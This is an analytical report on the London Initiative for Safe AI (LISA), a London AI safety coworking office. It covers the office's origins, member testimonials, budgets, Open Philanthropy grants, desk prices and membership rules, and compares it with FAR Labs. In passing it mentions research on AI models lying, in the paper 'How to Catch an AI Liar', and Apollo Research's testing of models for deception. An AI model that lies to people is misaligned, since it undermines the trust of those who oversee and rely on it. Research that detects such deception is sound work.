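Before LISA existed, MATS had desks in London through Conjecture, a London AI company. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a $245,000 award to Conjecture in April 2023 for the London extension of the third MATS cohort. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Conjecture a grant to provide office space and operations support for another extension.

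The third cohort's extension, known as MATS 3.1, worked from an office in Moorgate, in the City of London. ARENA ran its second course there in May and June 2023. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall thanked the MATS London team for its help. At least one independent researcher, Hoagy Cunningham, also had a desk there. People who used the Moorgate office later called it LISA, or an earlier version of LISA, so some of the successes LISA reports began before LISA itself opened.

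The founders incorporated LISA's legal entity, Safe AI London Ltd, on 19 June 2023, according to the company-data site Endole. Four of the six founding team members had worked for MATS. MATS's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, became unpaid directors of LISA. Mike Brozowski, who had managed MATS's business operations in London, became Operations Director, and Joe Murray joined from the same team. The Research Director, James Fox, was finishing a doctorate in technical AI safety at Oxford.

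Because of these ties, LISA had members from the start. MATS had told applicants to its summer 2023 course that the four-month autumn extension would probably be in London. LISA opened in September, and many of that summer's participants applied to continue in London or Berkeley.

The founders soon wanted a larger office. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues told a reader of their announcement that LISA would probably move to the Old Street and Shoreditch area within months. They liked that the area was near the technology companies at King's Cross and the stations for Oxford, Cambridge and the continent. By November 2024 LISA was advertising for a front-of-house coordinator at Old Street, and the Charity Commission gives its address as 25 Holywell Row, a few minutes' walk from Old Street station. LISA was still there when it agreed to take its much larger space at King's Cross.

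### The gap LISA set out to fill

Fox and colleagues based their theory of change on a pipeline from motivated newcomers to researchers who produce important work. They thought the worst blockage came near the end, when people had finished MATS or a relevant doctorate but had no position where they could use their training. LISA would give these people desks, colleagues and some financial stability, and they would then produce better research, find jobs in the field or build lasting organizations.

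LISA's founders believed that researchers are less productive alone, and wanted most support to go to people who already had a mentor or collaborators. They made an exception for those with an outstanding record who seemed likely to work well with new people. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of desks, but it favoured researchers who had a good chance of succeeding elsewhere.

New organizations, in the founders' view, faced four barriers:

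- **Networks.** It is hard to find co-founders, early employees and collaborators without already knowing many people in the field.
- **Legal work.** Researchers have to set up a body that can receive grants, which takes time away from research.
- **Unsuitable offices.** In an ordinary office, strangers may overhear sensitive conversations. There is also nobody to help install PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, or to look for flaws in a new idea.
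- **Recognition.** A very small group struggles to attract well-known speakers or hold an event that people notice.

An office can lower three of these barriers largely by bringing the right people into one building. Sharing an office doesn't make the legal work easier, because a fiscal sponsor still has to answer to funders for how other people's projects spend their money, and an employer of record still takes on legal duties to staff it does not manage.

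The case for London rested on its institutions and its people. Fox and colleagues described it as the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. The British government had hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded its AI Safety Institute. London also had many researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Without a London office, many of them would have worked at home.

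One reader of the announcement objected that the theory of change gave no dates and did not assign responsibility for each step. The reader also worried that its final stages depended on a single route to safer AI that could fail at many points.

The founders also raised the objection that, if a few exceptional researchers do most of the important work, those people might all take jobs in industry and never need LISA. Fox and colleagues replied that they would count it as a success if a Resident got a safety job at a company, and that LISA could also support research that companies neglected. They expected some of the ideas at LISA to fail, too, as a sign that it was backing a wide enough range. These answers are reasonable, but they make the lack of targets matter more, because it is hard to say what would count against the office if it is good for Residents to stay or leave and normal for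 some of them to fail.

### Services promised and delivered

LISA announced a longer list of services than FAR Labs did. It provided most of the everyday ones but appears never to have launched the three that would have made it most like an incubator.

| Service in the early plans | What happened |
|---|---|
| Desks, meeting rooms and access at all hours | In use from the start, and still on offer to programmes in 2025 |
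| Shared meals | Tenants described lunches and dinners in 2023 |
| Talks and social events | Talks twice a week in 2023; public events continued in 2026 |
| Immigration and accommodation support | On offer from the start, but with no published figures on use |
| Fiscal sponsorship | "Upcoming" in the announcement; no sign of a launch |
| Employer of record | "Upcoming" in the announcement; no sign of a launch |
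| Research fellowships | Planned for about ten people; no sign of a launch |

Early speakers at LISA included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and author of a standard AI textbook, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. LISA was still running events in 2026, including a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill. These events helped small groups gain recognition, or at least gave newcomers a chance to question well-known researchers.

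The fellowships would have gone to people who had already shown they could do good safety research, for instance at MATS or during a doctorate. In its funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, LISA budgeted about $100,000 a year for each fellow. Fellows would have met the Research Director regularly for criticism and advice, and reported on their progress every three months.

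The fellowships had the best evidence behind them of any part of LISA's plan, because they most resembled Start-Up Chile's entrepreneurship school. But they appeared only in the most expensive of its three proposed budgets, so they would be cut first if donors gave less than LISA hoped.

By early 2025 LISA was presenting itself mainly as an office. When it advertised for its first chief executive, a role Fox and Brozowski had covered jointly until then, LISA called the coworking space its "primary project". It said the new chief executive would have "scope to develop new programmes", but did not mention fellowships, fiscal sponsorship or an employer of record. In September 2025 LISA was using a list of benefits for visiting programmes that included 32-inch monitors and a weekly breakfast club, but no legal or employment services.

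Funders may have influenced this. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London coworking space* describes a two-year grant for the coworking space. But its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a later, larger grant that LISA could use more freely. The office was also growing, and its five full-time staff already had to run a building and set up a new charity. Holding other organizations' grants would have added work and legal risk.

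LISA's statement of its purpose also changed. In the Manifund request, it planned to build a home for safety research by "incubating individual AI safety researchers and small organisations". In a revised version of their announcement, Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA's mission was to "accommodate professional AI safety projects". LISA's later strategy overview refers to education, research and the public benefit. This wording is close to the legal purposes on the charity register, so charity law may explain some of the changes. The newer description is also closer to what LISA provided.

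### Saved chores, a first hire and borrowed staff

In late 2023 LISA gathered written accounts from five member organizations. Three were young organizations with their own staff. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, Leap Labs works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), and BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety. The other two were the training programmes MATS and ARENA.

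All three young organizations were glad to have fewer chores. Marius Hobbhahn wrote in LISA's collection that Apollo no longer had to organize food or buy some of its office equipment. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs and Will Saunter of BlueDot also reported less administrative work. None of them estimated the hours saved or compared LISA with a commercial coworking space. Their reports show that LISA worked as an office, but not that they needed a specialist one.

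Leap Labs' first full-time research hire is a better argument for a specialist office. Rumbelow first met this employee, a graduate of ARENA, at LISA. ARENA had brought newly trained people into the building, so Rumbelow could get to know one of them before she had to choose among strangers' applications. A commercial landlord could hardly have arranged that. An unsuitable first hire can use up much of a small group's money and time, so meeting a candidate this way could have helped Leap Labs more than a year of free lunches.

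Leap Labs might have found the same person without LISA, because ARENA wanted to place its graduates and an organization in the same city could have asked ARENA for names. The office probably made the meeting easier and gave Rumbelow better information, which is a smaller benefit than making possible a hire that would not otherwise have happened.

When BlueDot needed more facilitators at the last minute for in-person workshops with the British government, it found them among the people at LISA. BlueDot had over 2,000 course graduates at the time, but most of them were presumably busy or far away, and getting answers from an alumni list takes time. At LISA, Saunter's team could ask suitable people in person.

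Rumbelow also wrote that members could often personally introduce one another to people in government and at other research groups. A British civil servant working with BlueDot regularly used the office and could ask safety researchers questions directly. An anonymous researcher in LISA's collection of individual accounts also credited the office with introductions to relevant people in government. These contacts may have been unusually useful in late 2023, when the government was building its AI Safety Institute and officials had few experts of their own to ask.

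The claims about research collaboration are less specific. Hobbhahn said talks and conversations over meals had led to several joint projects, but did not describe them. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS, reported that one participant had taken a job at a LISA member organization and that several others had started projects with members they had not worked with closely before. These new partnerships are more encouraging than what happened at the Lightcone Offices, where strangers seldom started projects together.

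Sleight also wrote that the MATS extension that autumn "would not have been possible without LISA". This is hard to take literally, because MATS had already run an extension in Moorgate with Conjecture's help. With only one team member in London, MATS would have had trouble finding and running another office at short notice, but it would probably have managed something smaller or less convenient.

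For individual researchers, the main benefit was often company. Sohaib Imran of Lancaster University found it hard to work alone and thought having colleagues around created a helpful illusion that he was accountable to them. He estimated that LISA had raised his productivity by nearly 50%. He also valued the lunchtime talks on Tuesdays and Thursdays because he could speak informally with senior researchers afterward. He was planning a paper on whether language models can recognize their own situation. Simon Lermen of MATS described his time at LISA as one of his most productive periods.

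Imran did not explain how he reached his figure, and nobody can measure their own research productivity to within a few percentage points. Someone who struggles to work alone plausibly gets more done among colleagues, but much of that benefit could come from any friendly office. An anonymous MATS participant who had also considered LEAH, another shared workspace in London, offered a more useful comparison. They thought LISA was better than either LEAH or home, but added that personal circumstances explained part of the difference.

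### How Hoagy Cunningham got to Anthropic

Cunningham's account is the most detailed and best shows how an office might change someone's career. In early 2023 he was an independent researcher with a first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. He was near the end of his first project and not satisfied with its quality. He worked in the British Library, where he got through a reasonable amount each day but hardly spoke to anyone, and he spent weeks without making real progress. He also had to leave when the library closed, even if he wanted to work late or at the weekend.

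He moved to the Moorgate office in about April. According to his account in LISA's collection, he immediately had more energy and ideas, and came to understand much better what other junior researchers were doing. The people around him had places at MATS, so he was getting some of the programme's benefits before he had a place himself.

Many conversations in the office were about *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper by Anthropic researchers. Superposition is the idea that a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. Cunningham began thinking about how to separate the concepts, partly alone and partly with another researcher.

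He then emailed his thoughts to a third researcher, who referred him to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had already made significant progress in the same direction with sparse autoencoders but did not have time to continue. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a long list of patterns and approximates each moment of activity by combining only a few of them. If the method works, each pattern corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as a topic or a feature of grammar.

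Cunningham took over the project. Sharkey became his mentor at MATS, and they had a productive summer. In September 2023 Cunningham and his co-authors published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic's own work on the same problem cited the blog posts that had led up to the paper, and by the end of the year Anthropic had offered Cunningham a full-time job.

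The office clearly mattered when Cunningham chose his question. He might have read the superposition paper in the library, but he would have had nobody there to discuss it with. The office mattered less directly to his introduction to Sharkey, whom he could have emailed from anywhere once he had something to ask. He was also lucky that Sharkey was willing to hand over a promising project, something nobody running an office could have arranged.

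Cunningham thought he might have had a 50% chance of getting into MATS without the office. He also thought his work would probably have been much worse and that he would have been unlikely to get a job offer in that round. He expected he would have done about six more months of independent research.

The 50% covers only one of several steps. Suppose that even after entering MATS he would have had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of producing work good enough for the same offer. His total chance would then have been 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so by his own reckoning the office made a large difference. But he made the estimate after everything had gone well, when each step can easily look essential. He might also have got a similar job six months later. In that case the office saved him six months, which is valuable but much less than a whole career.

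The effect on the field is smaller still, because Sharkey had already developed the idea and Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders within weeks of Cunningham's paper. Other researchers would probably have shown that the method worked on language models at about the same time, although Anthropic's citations suggest that it found his team's posts useful.

Cunningham's most important months also came before LISA opened. He benefited from a room full of MATS participants who had related interests and were available at any hour, and LISA later offered much the same thing. Readers can therefore learn little from his story about the services LISA added. He went on to take a job at a large AI company, which LISA counts as a success although it did not create a new organization.

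### The papers LISA credits to its office

In the Manifund request, LISA listed five recent papers, including Cunningham's, with authors who worked mainly from its offices. *How to Catch an AI Liar* described a way to detect a model's lies by asking it unrelated questions afterwards. *The Reversal Curse* showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. *Taken out of context* studied whether models could become aware of their own situation, and *Copy Suppression* explained what one small component of a language model does.

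The five papers on LISA's list are substantial, and several became well known. All five came out in September or early October 2023, within about five weeks of LISA's opening, so most of the research must have been done earlier, in Moorgate, Berkeley or wherever else the authors were. The list is good evidence that capable people chose to work at LISA, but much weaker evidence about whether the office made them more capable.

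Nanda, who supervised *Copy Suppression*, told LISA that two of his MATS participants, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, had used the office and done excellent work, and that he was glad it had been there to host them. He did not claim that they would have done worse elsewhere.

McDougall and Cunningham prepared together at LISA for interviews with Anthropic, and both received offers. McDougall was confident that he would not have received his without the office and the people in it. Practicing with a friend who faces the same interview is plausibly useful, but the office probably helped mainly by introducing them, since they could have practiced elsewhere once they knew each other.

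Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR AI, gave a smaller, more believable example. He was building on a paper by Conmy and could ask him about it in person while visiting LISA. He also discussed autoencoders with Cunningham. A good answer from an author can save days of guesswork about how an experiment was run. Miller was only a visitor, so people who never rent a desk can evidently get some of an office's benefits.

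### Who wrote the testimonials

LISA used these accounts to raise money. Its Manifund request linked to them under the heading "Researchers like it at LISA" as evidence that members valued the office. The tenants had an interest in LISA being well funded, since it could then lower their fees or offer them more.

Four of the five organizational accounts came from Hobbhahn, Rumbelow, Sleight and McDougall, who were all on LISA's advisory board, which helped decide on admissions. Saunter, who wrote the fifth, was not on the board, but his BlueDot colleague Jamie Bernardi was. Fox and colleagues wrote that everyone on the board believed in LISA's mission and had contributed significantly to founding it, so every organization that praised the office had some part in creating it.

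The visitors were not all outsiders either. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, wrote that the community had impressed him during a stay of several days. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* now lists him as a trustee of LISA, alongside Kidd of MATS. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, thought London needed a shared space and that LISA was the only real candidate. His comment is more about London's need for an office than about how well LISA worked.

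The writers may still have been sincere. Founders know best what takes up their time, and people who find an office useful are more likely to help run it. Hobbhahn and Saunter both wanted their organizations to stay. Apollo did, and in 2026 LASR Labs still listed Apollo among the organizations applicants would find at LISA. A tenant's decision to keep paying for desks is stronger evidence of an office's usefulness than written praise, though tenants also stay because moving is a nuisance.

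The accounts of specific events deserve more weight than general ones. Rumbelow would have had little reason to invent where she met an employee, and colleagues could have corrected her. Claims about what would have happened without LISA are much weaker, even from honest people, because nobody observed it.

The larger problem is that someone who found the office noisy, made no useful contacts and went back to working at home would not have been asked to write. A researcher whom LISA had turned away would not have been asked either, and might have joined MATS or Anthropic without its help.

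LISA could have filled part of this gap itself. Its founders planned to evaluate Residents' impact routinely, to check that LISA was still the best place to support their work. Those reviews would presumably cover Residents who were doing badly as well as those doing well, so publishing the results would be more useful than publishing more testimonials.

The collection contains one clear complaint. The anonymous MATS participant who preferred LISA to LEAH wrote that the high fees LISA had to charge deterred many people and so limited how much members could gain from one another. The complaint may well be fair, but it also suited a funding request, because the obvious remedy was a larger subsidy.

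## What the offices cost and who pays

Tenants and donors share the cost of both offices, but FAR AI and LISA planned to divide it differently. LISA asked donors for enough to run its whole office, and for more if the donors wanted places in the office to be cheaper. FAR AI wanted members' dues to cover the daily running costs of FAR Labs.

### LISA's three budgets

In its Manifund request, LISA offered donors three possible annual budgets for an office with room for 120 researchers. The first covered LISA's staff and a minimal office. The second added subsidized places for individual researchers and new organizations, and the third added ten research fellowships.

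| Budget | Cost per year | Per person, with 120 people | Per person, with 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and minimal office | $1.22 million | $10,200 | $13,600 |
| With subsidized places | $2.28 million | $19,000 | $25,300 |
| With ten fellowships as well | $3.74 million | – | – |

The last column is probably more realistic, since ARENA has counted 80 to 100 people in the office. With only 90 people sharing the fixed costs, each place costs a third more. Dividing the third budget the same way would mean little, because most of the extra money would go to ten people.

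These figures are planned rather than actual spending, and LISA offered the details only to donors who asked. It is unclear what the second budget's extra $1.06 million would have bought. It comes to about $740 a month for each of the 120 places, close to what LISA later charged for a desk, so it may have been meant to replace desk fees. If so, the first budget left tenants to pay part of the cost, and a place costs closer to $19,000 than $10,200.

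The request also leaves part of the third budget unexplained. Ten fellows at about $100,000 each account for only $1.0 million of the last $1.46 million. The other $460,000 might have paid for supervision, recruitment or computing.

Even $19,000 is small next to the cost of a researcher, which Apollo put at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. At $200,000, the place would pay for itself if it made the researcher about 10% more productive. But that compares LISA with no office at all. If an ordinary desk costs $5,000 a year less, LISA has to add only 2.5% more than the ordinary desk would. For an independent researcher who costs $50,000, it would have to add 10%. (The $5,000 and $50,000 are invented.)

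### What donors gave LISA

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Lightspeed Grants, a grantmaking programme, paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy has made at least four grants to LISA in its own name.

| Date | Grant | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | General support | $237,000 | $237,000 |
| March 2024 | London coworking space, over two years | £640,000 | $821,000 |
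| July 2024 | General support | £563,600 | $739,000 |
| March 2025 | General support (2025) | £1,268,000 | $1,647,000 |

The four grants total about $3.4 million. If the last one had to cover a year, they averaged roughly $1.5 million a year from November 2023 to March 2026, which is more than LISA's first budget and much less than its second. LISA also collected fees. Ninety people paying its 2025 price for a dedicated desk would have brought in about £580,000 a year after tax, raising the total almost to the second budget, though some people probably paid less.

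LISA's accounts for its first year show thin reserves. According to Endole, it had five employees on 30 June 2024, net assets of about £303,000 and less than £26,000 in the bank. That cash would have run the basic office for about ten days. LISA's position was better than its bank balance alone would indicate, because it had other assets worth about £490,000 and Open Philanthropy awarded it another £563,600 in July. But its net assets equalled less than four months of the basic budget, so a late renewal could have caused serious trouble.

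The accounts do not include turnover, so they do not show how much came from fees and how much from grants. The Charity Commission entry for LISA had no figures for income or spending in September 2025 either.

LISA's costs will be much higher at King's Cross. At £80 per square foot, a rent invented for illustration, the 82,000 square feet it has agreed to take would cost about £6.6 million a year, roughly two and a half times the four grants combined. New tenants often get some months free, and LISA may have negotiated a discount, but it will still need far more fee income, far larger grants, or both. It will also depend more on large tenants that can pay the full price than it does at Old Street.

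### Dues at FAR Labs

In October 2023 FAR AI said that members' dues would pay for the daily running of the office, and grants would pay for programmes, outside visitors and workshops. It reported that the office was running "at cost/a slight loss" and said it wanted members to support the space fully eventually. FAR AI later wrote on its *Programs* page that long memberships were priced to cover operating costs, but it gave no price.

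FAR AI's tax filing for 2024 suggests that dues covered well under half the cost of the FAR Labs office. According to Siviq's copy of the filing, FAR AI spent $1,142,509 on the office and its programmes that year, or between $22,900 and $28,600 for each of the office's 40 to 50 members. FAR AI earned $429,091 from all its services, which is 38% of that spending, and dues were probably only part of those earnings because FAR AI also does paid consulting.

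FAR AI may still have met its target, because the $1.14 million includes the weekly seminar and the team-in-residence programme, which it always meant to fund from grants. The figure also probably includes desks for FAR AI's own researchers, who would have no reason to pay dues to their employer. If a third of the members were FAR AI staff and everyone cost the same, about $380,000 would go to hosting its own staff, leaving $760,000 for everyone else. Dues of at most $429,000 would leave at least $330,000 for donors to cover, a plausible amount for a year of programmes and visitors.

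Open Philanthropy covered much of the difference. After an initial $280,000 for the office in 2023, it recommended $1.7 million over three years in 2024. That is about $567,000 a year, or half of what FAR AI spent on the office in 2024. FAR Labs and LISA are therefore more alike than they appear from their plans, since both charge fees and need large grants. But FAR Labs' 2024 grant covers three years, so it can plan further ahead than LISA.

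Some of the cost comes from providing staff and food for a small number of people. The director of FAR Labs earned about $161,000 in 2024, including benefits, or roughly $3,600 for each of 45 members. LISA offered its first chief executive £95,000 to £125,000, but could spread the salary over about twice as many people. Across the whole institute, FAR AI spent $433,000 on meals and catering, compared with $517,000 on premises, though its conferences must account for some of the food.

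### The price of a desk

LISA's price list from August 2025 is the clearest source on what a tenant pays. All its prices include value added tax (VAT), a 20% sales tax.

| | Day | Week | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot desk (any free desk) | £30 | £120 | £450 |
| Dedicated space, per place | – | – | £648 |
| Lunch and dinner | £17 | £85 | £340 |

Paying for the hot desk by the day is cheaper for someone who comes in fewer than 15 days a month. The £340 price for meals is exactly forty times the single-meal price of £8.50, so people who skip dinner lose no discount by buying meals singly.

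For Hanna and Joel, two dedicated places with all meals would cost £23,712 a year (about $31,000), or nearly 8% of their $400,000 grant. Without meals, the places would cost £15,552, about 5% of the grant.

A fair comparison with an ordinary London office has to account for VAT and meals, which commercial landlords usually leave out of their quotes. Without VAT, LISA's price of £648 a month is £540. A company with taxable sales can often reclaim VAT, but a research nonprofit with no sales usually can't. If a coworking firm near Old Street quoted £400, again an invented figure, the price with VAT would be £480. Hanna and Joel would then pay £168 a month more for each desk at LISA, or about £4,000 a year more for both. One good lead on a first hire could be worth that, but if they never meet anyone useful, they will have paid extra for much the same desk.

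In the Bay Area, the closest published price comes from Mox, a San Francisco coworking space for AI safety and other work that it considers important. Mox charges $800 a month for a dedicated desk and $3,200 or more for a four-person private office. It describes these prices as subsidized, so they are not ordinary commercial rates. Meals are not included. Mox quotes about $15 to $20 a meal when it caters for visiting programmes, so forty meals a month would add $600 to $800 and bring the total for a desk to between $1,400 and $1,600.

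FAR Labs cost between $1,900 and $2,400 per member each month to run in 2024, including lunch and dinner. Part of the gap between that and Mox's price pays for seminars and visitors, which don't come with a bare desk. Mox's price is also being compared with a running cost, and FAR Labs members presumably pay less than the full cost, as Mox members do.

### Do the fees keep people out?

An anonymous MATS participant complained that LISA's high fees limit what members gain from one another. The simplest way to support this is to count the possible pairs of members. 120 people can form 7,140 pairs and 90 people can form 4,005, so losing a quarter of the people removes 44% of the pairs. This exaggerates the loss, because most pairs would never have talked about anything important, and Roche and colleagues found that firms in a large hub influenced one another only at short distances. But the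 remaining members do lose something when a person is missing, and no individual tenant's fee reflects that loss.

LISA's founders said they charged long-term residents different rates depending on their circumstances. They did not want money to stop anyone from doing leading AI safety research, so they asked people who could not pay to get in touch anyway. Some short-term visitors paid nothing.

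LISA was more guarded about discounts in its 2025 price list. It said it "may be able" to offer a subsidized rate if it thought this appropriate, but mentioned this only under hot desks, not under dedicated space. A two-person group that wanted its own room might still have negotiated a discount.

Both sides could be right, because LISA may have helped nearly everyone who asked while others saw the price and never applied. Asking for a discount means explaining one's finances to people who might later be colleagues or referees, without knowing whether the request will be granted. The people LISA most wanted to help, researchers who had finished their training but had no job, were also among the least able to pay. The number of people who asked for a lower rate and got one would settle part of the argument, but it would leave out those who never asked.

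A lower price makes most sense when desks are empty. If LISA has thirty free places and a researcher can afford £200 a month, hosting that person costs little beyond food and cleaning, so LISA keeps most of the £200. Once the office is full, the same discount means turning away someone who would pay the full rate or asking donors for the difference. LISA could publish a fixed lower rate for people without a salary so that they don't have to ask for a discount, which can be awkward, but some people who could pay more might choose that rate.

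### The same funder behind landlord and tenants

Open Philanthropy supported LISA directly and, through any fees ARENA paid to run its courses there, indirectly. It gave ARENA £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Two months later, LISA received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy.

This makes an office's income look safer than it is. A hypothetical office might get £500,000 a year from its main funder and £500,000 in fees. If tenants pay £300,000 of those fees from the same funder's grants, the office depends on that funder for 80% of its income, rather than the 50% it appears to. If the funder's priorities changed, the office could lose its grant and several of its tenants in the same year. The collapse of FTX showed how quickly a large donor can disappear, though a foundation that changes its priorities would probably give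 more notice.

LISA's plan to back a wide range of research gives little protection against this, because groups doing very different research may all need approval from the same few grantmakers. People working on an unpopular approach could struggle to get their own grant, and then to pay for a desk.

A funder still has good reasons to pay an office directly. A newcomer without a grant has no money for fees. A single grant to LISA is also simpler than adding a little office money to dozens of small grants, and it can keep desks available after one group leaves and before the next arrives. But when desks are cheap, the funder learns less about whether tenants value the office. If Open Philanthropy instead gave tenants the money and let them choose where to work, it would learn which of them preferred LISA at full price and which preferred an ordinary office.

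LISA recognized the problem, and in early 2025 it advertised for a chief executive who would find more donors and develop other sources of revenue. The advertisement named several funders from which a good candidate might already have raised money, starting with Open Philanthropy and including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. New donors would help only if they made their own judgements, since a foundation that gives because Open Philanthropy has given is likely to stop when Open Philanthropy stops.

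FAR AI depends on the same funder for much larger sums. Longterm Wiki lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025, which is probably most of the "over $30 million" that FAR AI announced. The grant's stated purposes do not include the office, whose own three-year grant should run out in about 2027.

FAR AI could keep FAR Labs open for a while if the office grant were not renewed. At the end of 2024 it held $7.7 million in net assets free of donor restrictions, nearly seven times what the office cost that year. Its directors would have to decide whether to spend that money on desks for other organizations or on FAR AI's own research. LISA's trustees would not face that choice because the office is LISA's main project, but they have no larger institute to help fund it.

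## How members are chosen, and how the rules changed

FAR AI and LISA both consider what applicants work on, so being able to pay is not enough to get a desk at either office. LISA's early rules also considered who could vouch for an applicant. The selection matters to every tenant because most of a specialist office's advantage over an ordinary one comes from the other people in it.

### How LISA judged its first applicants

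Fox and Brozowski, who ran LISA jointly at first, decided on applications with the advisory board. All five of LISA's first member organizations had someone on the board, so each had a say in who else joined.

The panel looked for agreement with LISA's mission, cultural fit and research competence. To judge competence, LISA asked for references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers, depending on the applicant's background. It also drew on its founders' experience choosing mentors and participants for MATS.

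LISA set its strictest requirements for residents. It said it would "predominantly" admit people with a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and it also wanted evidence of humility and curiosity. That wording allowed exceptions, but LISA did not explain what would justify one.

Cultural fit is harder to assess. It could mean that an applicant keeps confidences, takes criticism well and is pleasant to be around, or that the panel finds the applicant familiar. LISA's emphasis on humility and curiosity suggests that it meant the first, but two careful judges could still disagree about the same applicant.

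Despite the emphasis on research, the panel was flexible about subject, since BlueDot mainly teaches courses. One reader of LISA's announcement, who often held policy meetings in London, noted the 70/30 split between technical and non-technical work and suggested making more room for non-technical work. Fox and colleagues replied that the split was not rigid and that legal and political researchers were vital to presenting technical findings. They also expected many applications from people who would use the office only briefly, such as researchers visiting from the United States or experts in Britain who might come once or twice a week.

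When LISA asked for money on Manifund, it had advertised for members only by word of mouth, so most early applicants had probably heard about the office from someone who already knew it.

### From four kinds of membership to two

In its early rules LISA offered four kinds of membership. By December 2025 LISA offered two.

| Membership | What it gave | Offered in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Talks, workshops and other events | No |
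| Visiting | Communal areas, the office's Slack chat and desks to book, for people who mainly work elsewhere | Yes |
| Resident | A desk at any hour, meals and meeting rooms | No |
| Organization | Fixed and shared desks for staff, private offices when available, and space to run events or programmes | Yes |

LISA made the change sometime after May 2024, possibly as late as autumn 2025. It did not give a reason on its membership page, and it is unclear whether the three original criteria still apply. LISA still says at the top of the page that it wants to balance a diverse community against an office with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity".

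People probably lost little when affiliate membership ended. Affiliates mainly got access to talks, and by 2026 LISA had a public calendar where anyone could ask for a place at an event.

The loss of Resident membership matters more. LISA now gives "resident privileges" to the staff of member organizations, so an independent researcher who wants a permanent desk may have to join or start one of those organizations. The difference may be smaller in practice, because LISA's August 2025 price list included a monthly hot desk, which a visiting member might be able to book every month. However, LISA describes visiting membership as a way to work there occasionally.

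One plausible explanation is that admitting organizations takes less administration. If LISA admits an organization of eight, it makes one decision and sends one bill, and the organization has already interviewed its staff. Eight independent researchers would need eight sets of references and perhaps several discussions about what each could afford. The change also fits LISA's newer mission description, which refers to professional projects more than to individual researchers. But it made the office less useful to the people LISA's founders had most wanted to help, those who had finished their training and had no employer.

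On the same page, LISA reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from individual members, whole organizations, a single employee of a member organization, or a single participant in a programme. LISA could therefore bar one of Apollo's engineers while Apollo stayed, and Apollo would have to find that engineer a desk elsewhere.

An office needs to be able to act quickly if a member harasses someone or leaks a confidential conversation. A long formal procedure could leave other members sharing an office with that person for weeks. But in a field this small, being asked to leave could harm someone's chances of getting a job or grant, and members might avoid criticizing LISA if they feared losing their desks. LISA could keep the power to suspend people immediately but promise to give them reasons and let them appeal to a trustee.

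### What FAR Labs asks of applicants

FAR AI published a simpler test when it opened applications in October 2023. According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, members had to be actively working on technical or governance aspects of AI safety, or in a related area such as field-building, advocacy or fundraising. Someone who raised money for safety research could therefore qualify without doing research, which was less likely under LISA's criteria for Residents.

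FAR AI gave organizations priority over individuals from the start and planned to take only a few independent members. LISA moved in the same direction later, when it stopped offering Resident membership.

By November 2026, FAR AI was inviting applications on its *Programs* page from individuals and organizations "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI". Its examples were a researcher who needs a workplace for a particular project and an independent researcher looking for a supportive community. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the *Programs* page names the people who judge applications or mentions references.

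### Amira and Tom apply

Suppose two hypothetical researchers, Amira and Tom, are equally good. Amira, a software engineer in Leeds, has spent her evenings for a year repeating and extending an interpretability experiment. She has published careful results on her own blog, but nobody in the field knows her. Tom has just finished MATS and wants to continue his project.

Under LISA's first rules, Tom would have had a clear advantage over Amira. His MATS mentor could write the kind of reference LISA wanted, and Sleight, who represented MATS on the board, might already have known his work. He might not have needed to apply on his own, because LISA hosted the MATS extension. Amira's employer could confirm that she was a good engineer, but not that she was good at safety research. Her best chance was for someone on the board to read her blog. If McDougall or Rumbelow had been willing to spend an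 hour on a stranger's work, either could probably have judged it.

Otherwise, Amira could have become an affiliate, gone to talks and got to know a few members. Residents could host visitors, so one might have invited her for a day and later written her a reference. She might have needed several months to reach the position Tom was in when he applied.

Under the December 2025 rules, neither Tom nor Amira can become a Resident. Tom can still get a desk through the MATS extension or a job at a member organization. He and a friend from MATS can also start an organization and apply together. Amira can ask for visiting membership, which suits her as long as she keeps her job in Leeds. If she resigns to do research full time, she will have to persuade LISA to let her book a desk regularly, or find a co-founder.

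LISA has also held events for people like Amira. *How can I make AI go well?* was a mixer for professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. *Hackathon* was a low-pressure, non-technical event for people who felt that the usual routes into the field did not suit them. Neither event would give her a desk, but she might meet someone willing to read her results. The mixer had a waiting list, and the hackathon's hosts had to approve each registration.

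At FAR Labs, Amira seems to meet the basic requirement because she is actively working on AI safety. She could also ask to visit for four weeks and show people what she can do, which would probably help her more than going to evening events. But she would need to take a month off and pay for flights and a room in Berkeley. To stay longer, she would have to compete for one of a few independent places, and a foreign researcher would also need a suitable visa.

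Tom has no formal advantage at FAR Labs, but he may have an informal one, because MATS was one of the organizations in the office in 2023 and many people there would know what finishing the programme involves. When the rules are vague, staff can easily favour someone a colleague has worked with. LISA's early rules were harder on Amira, but they at least made it clear that she needed a reference.

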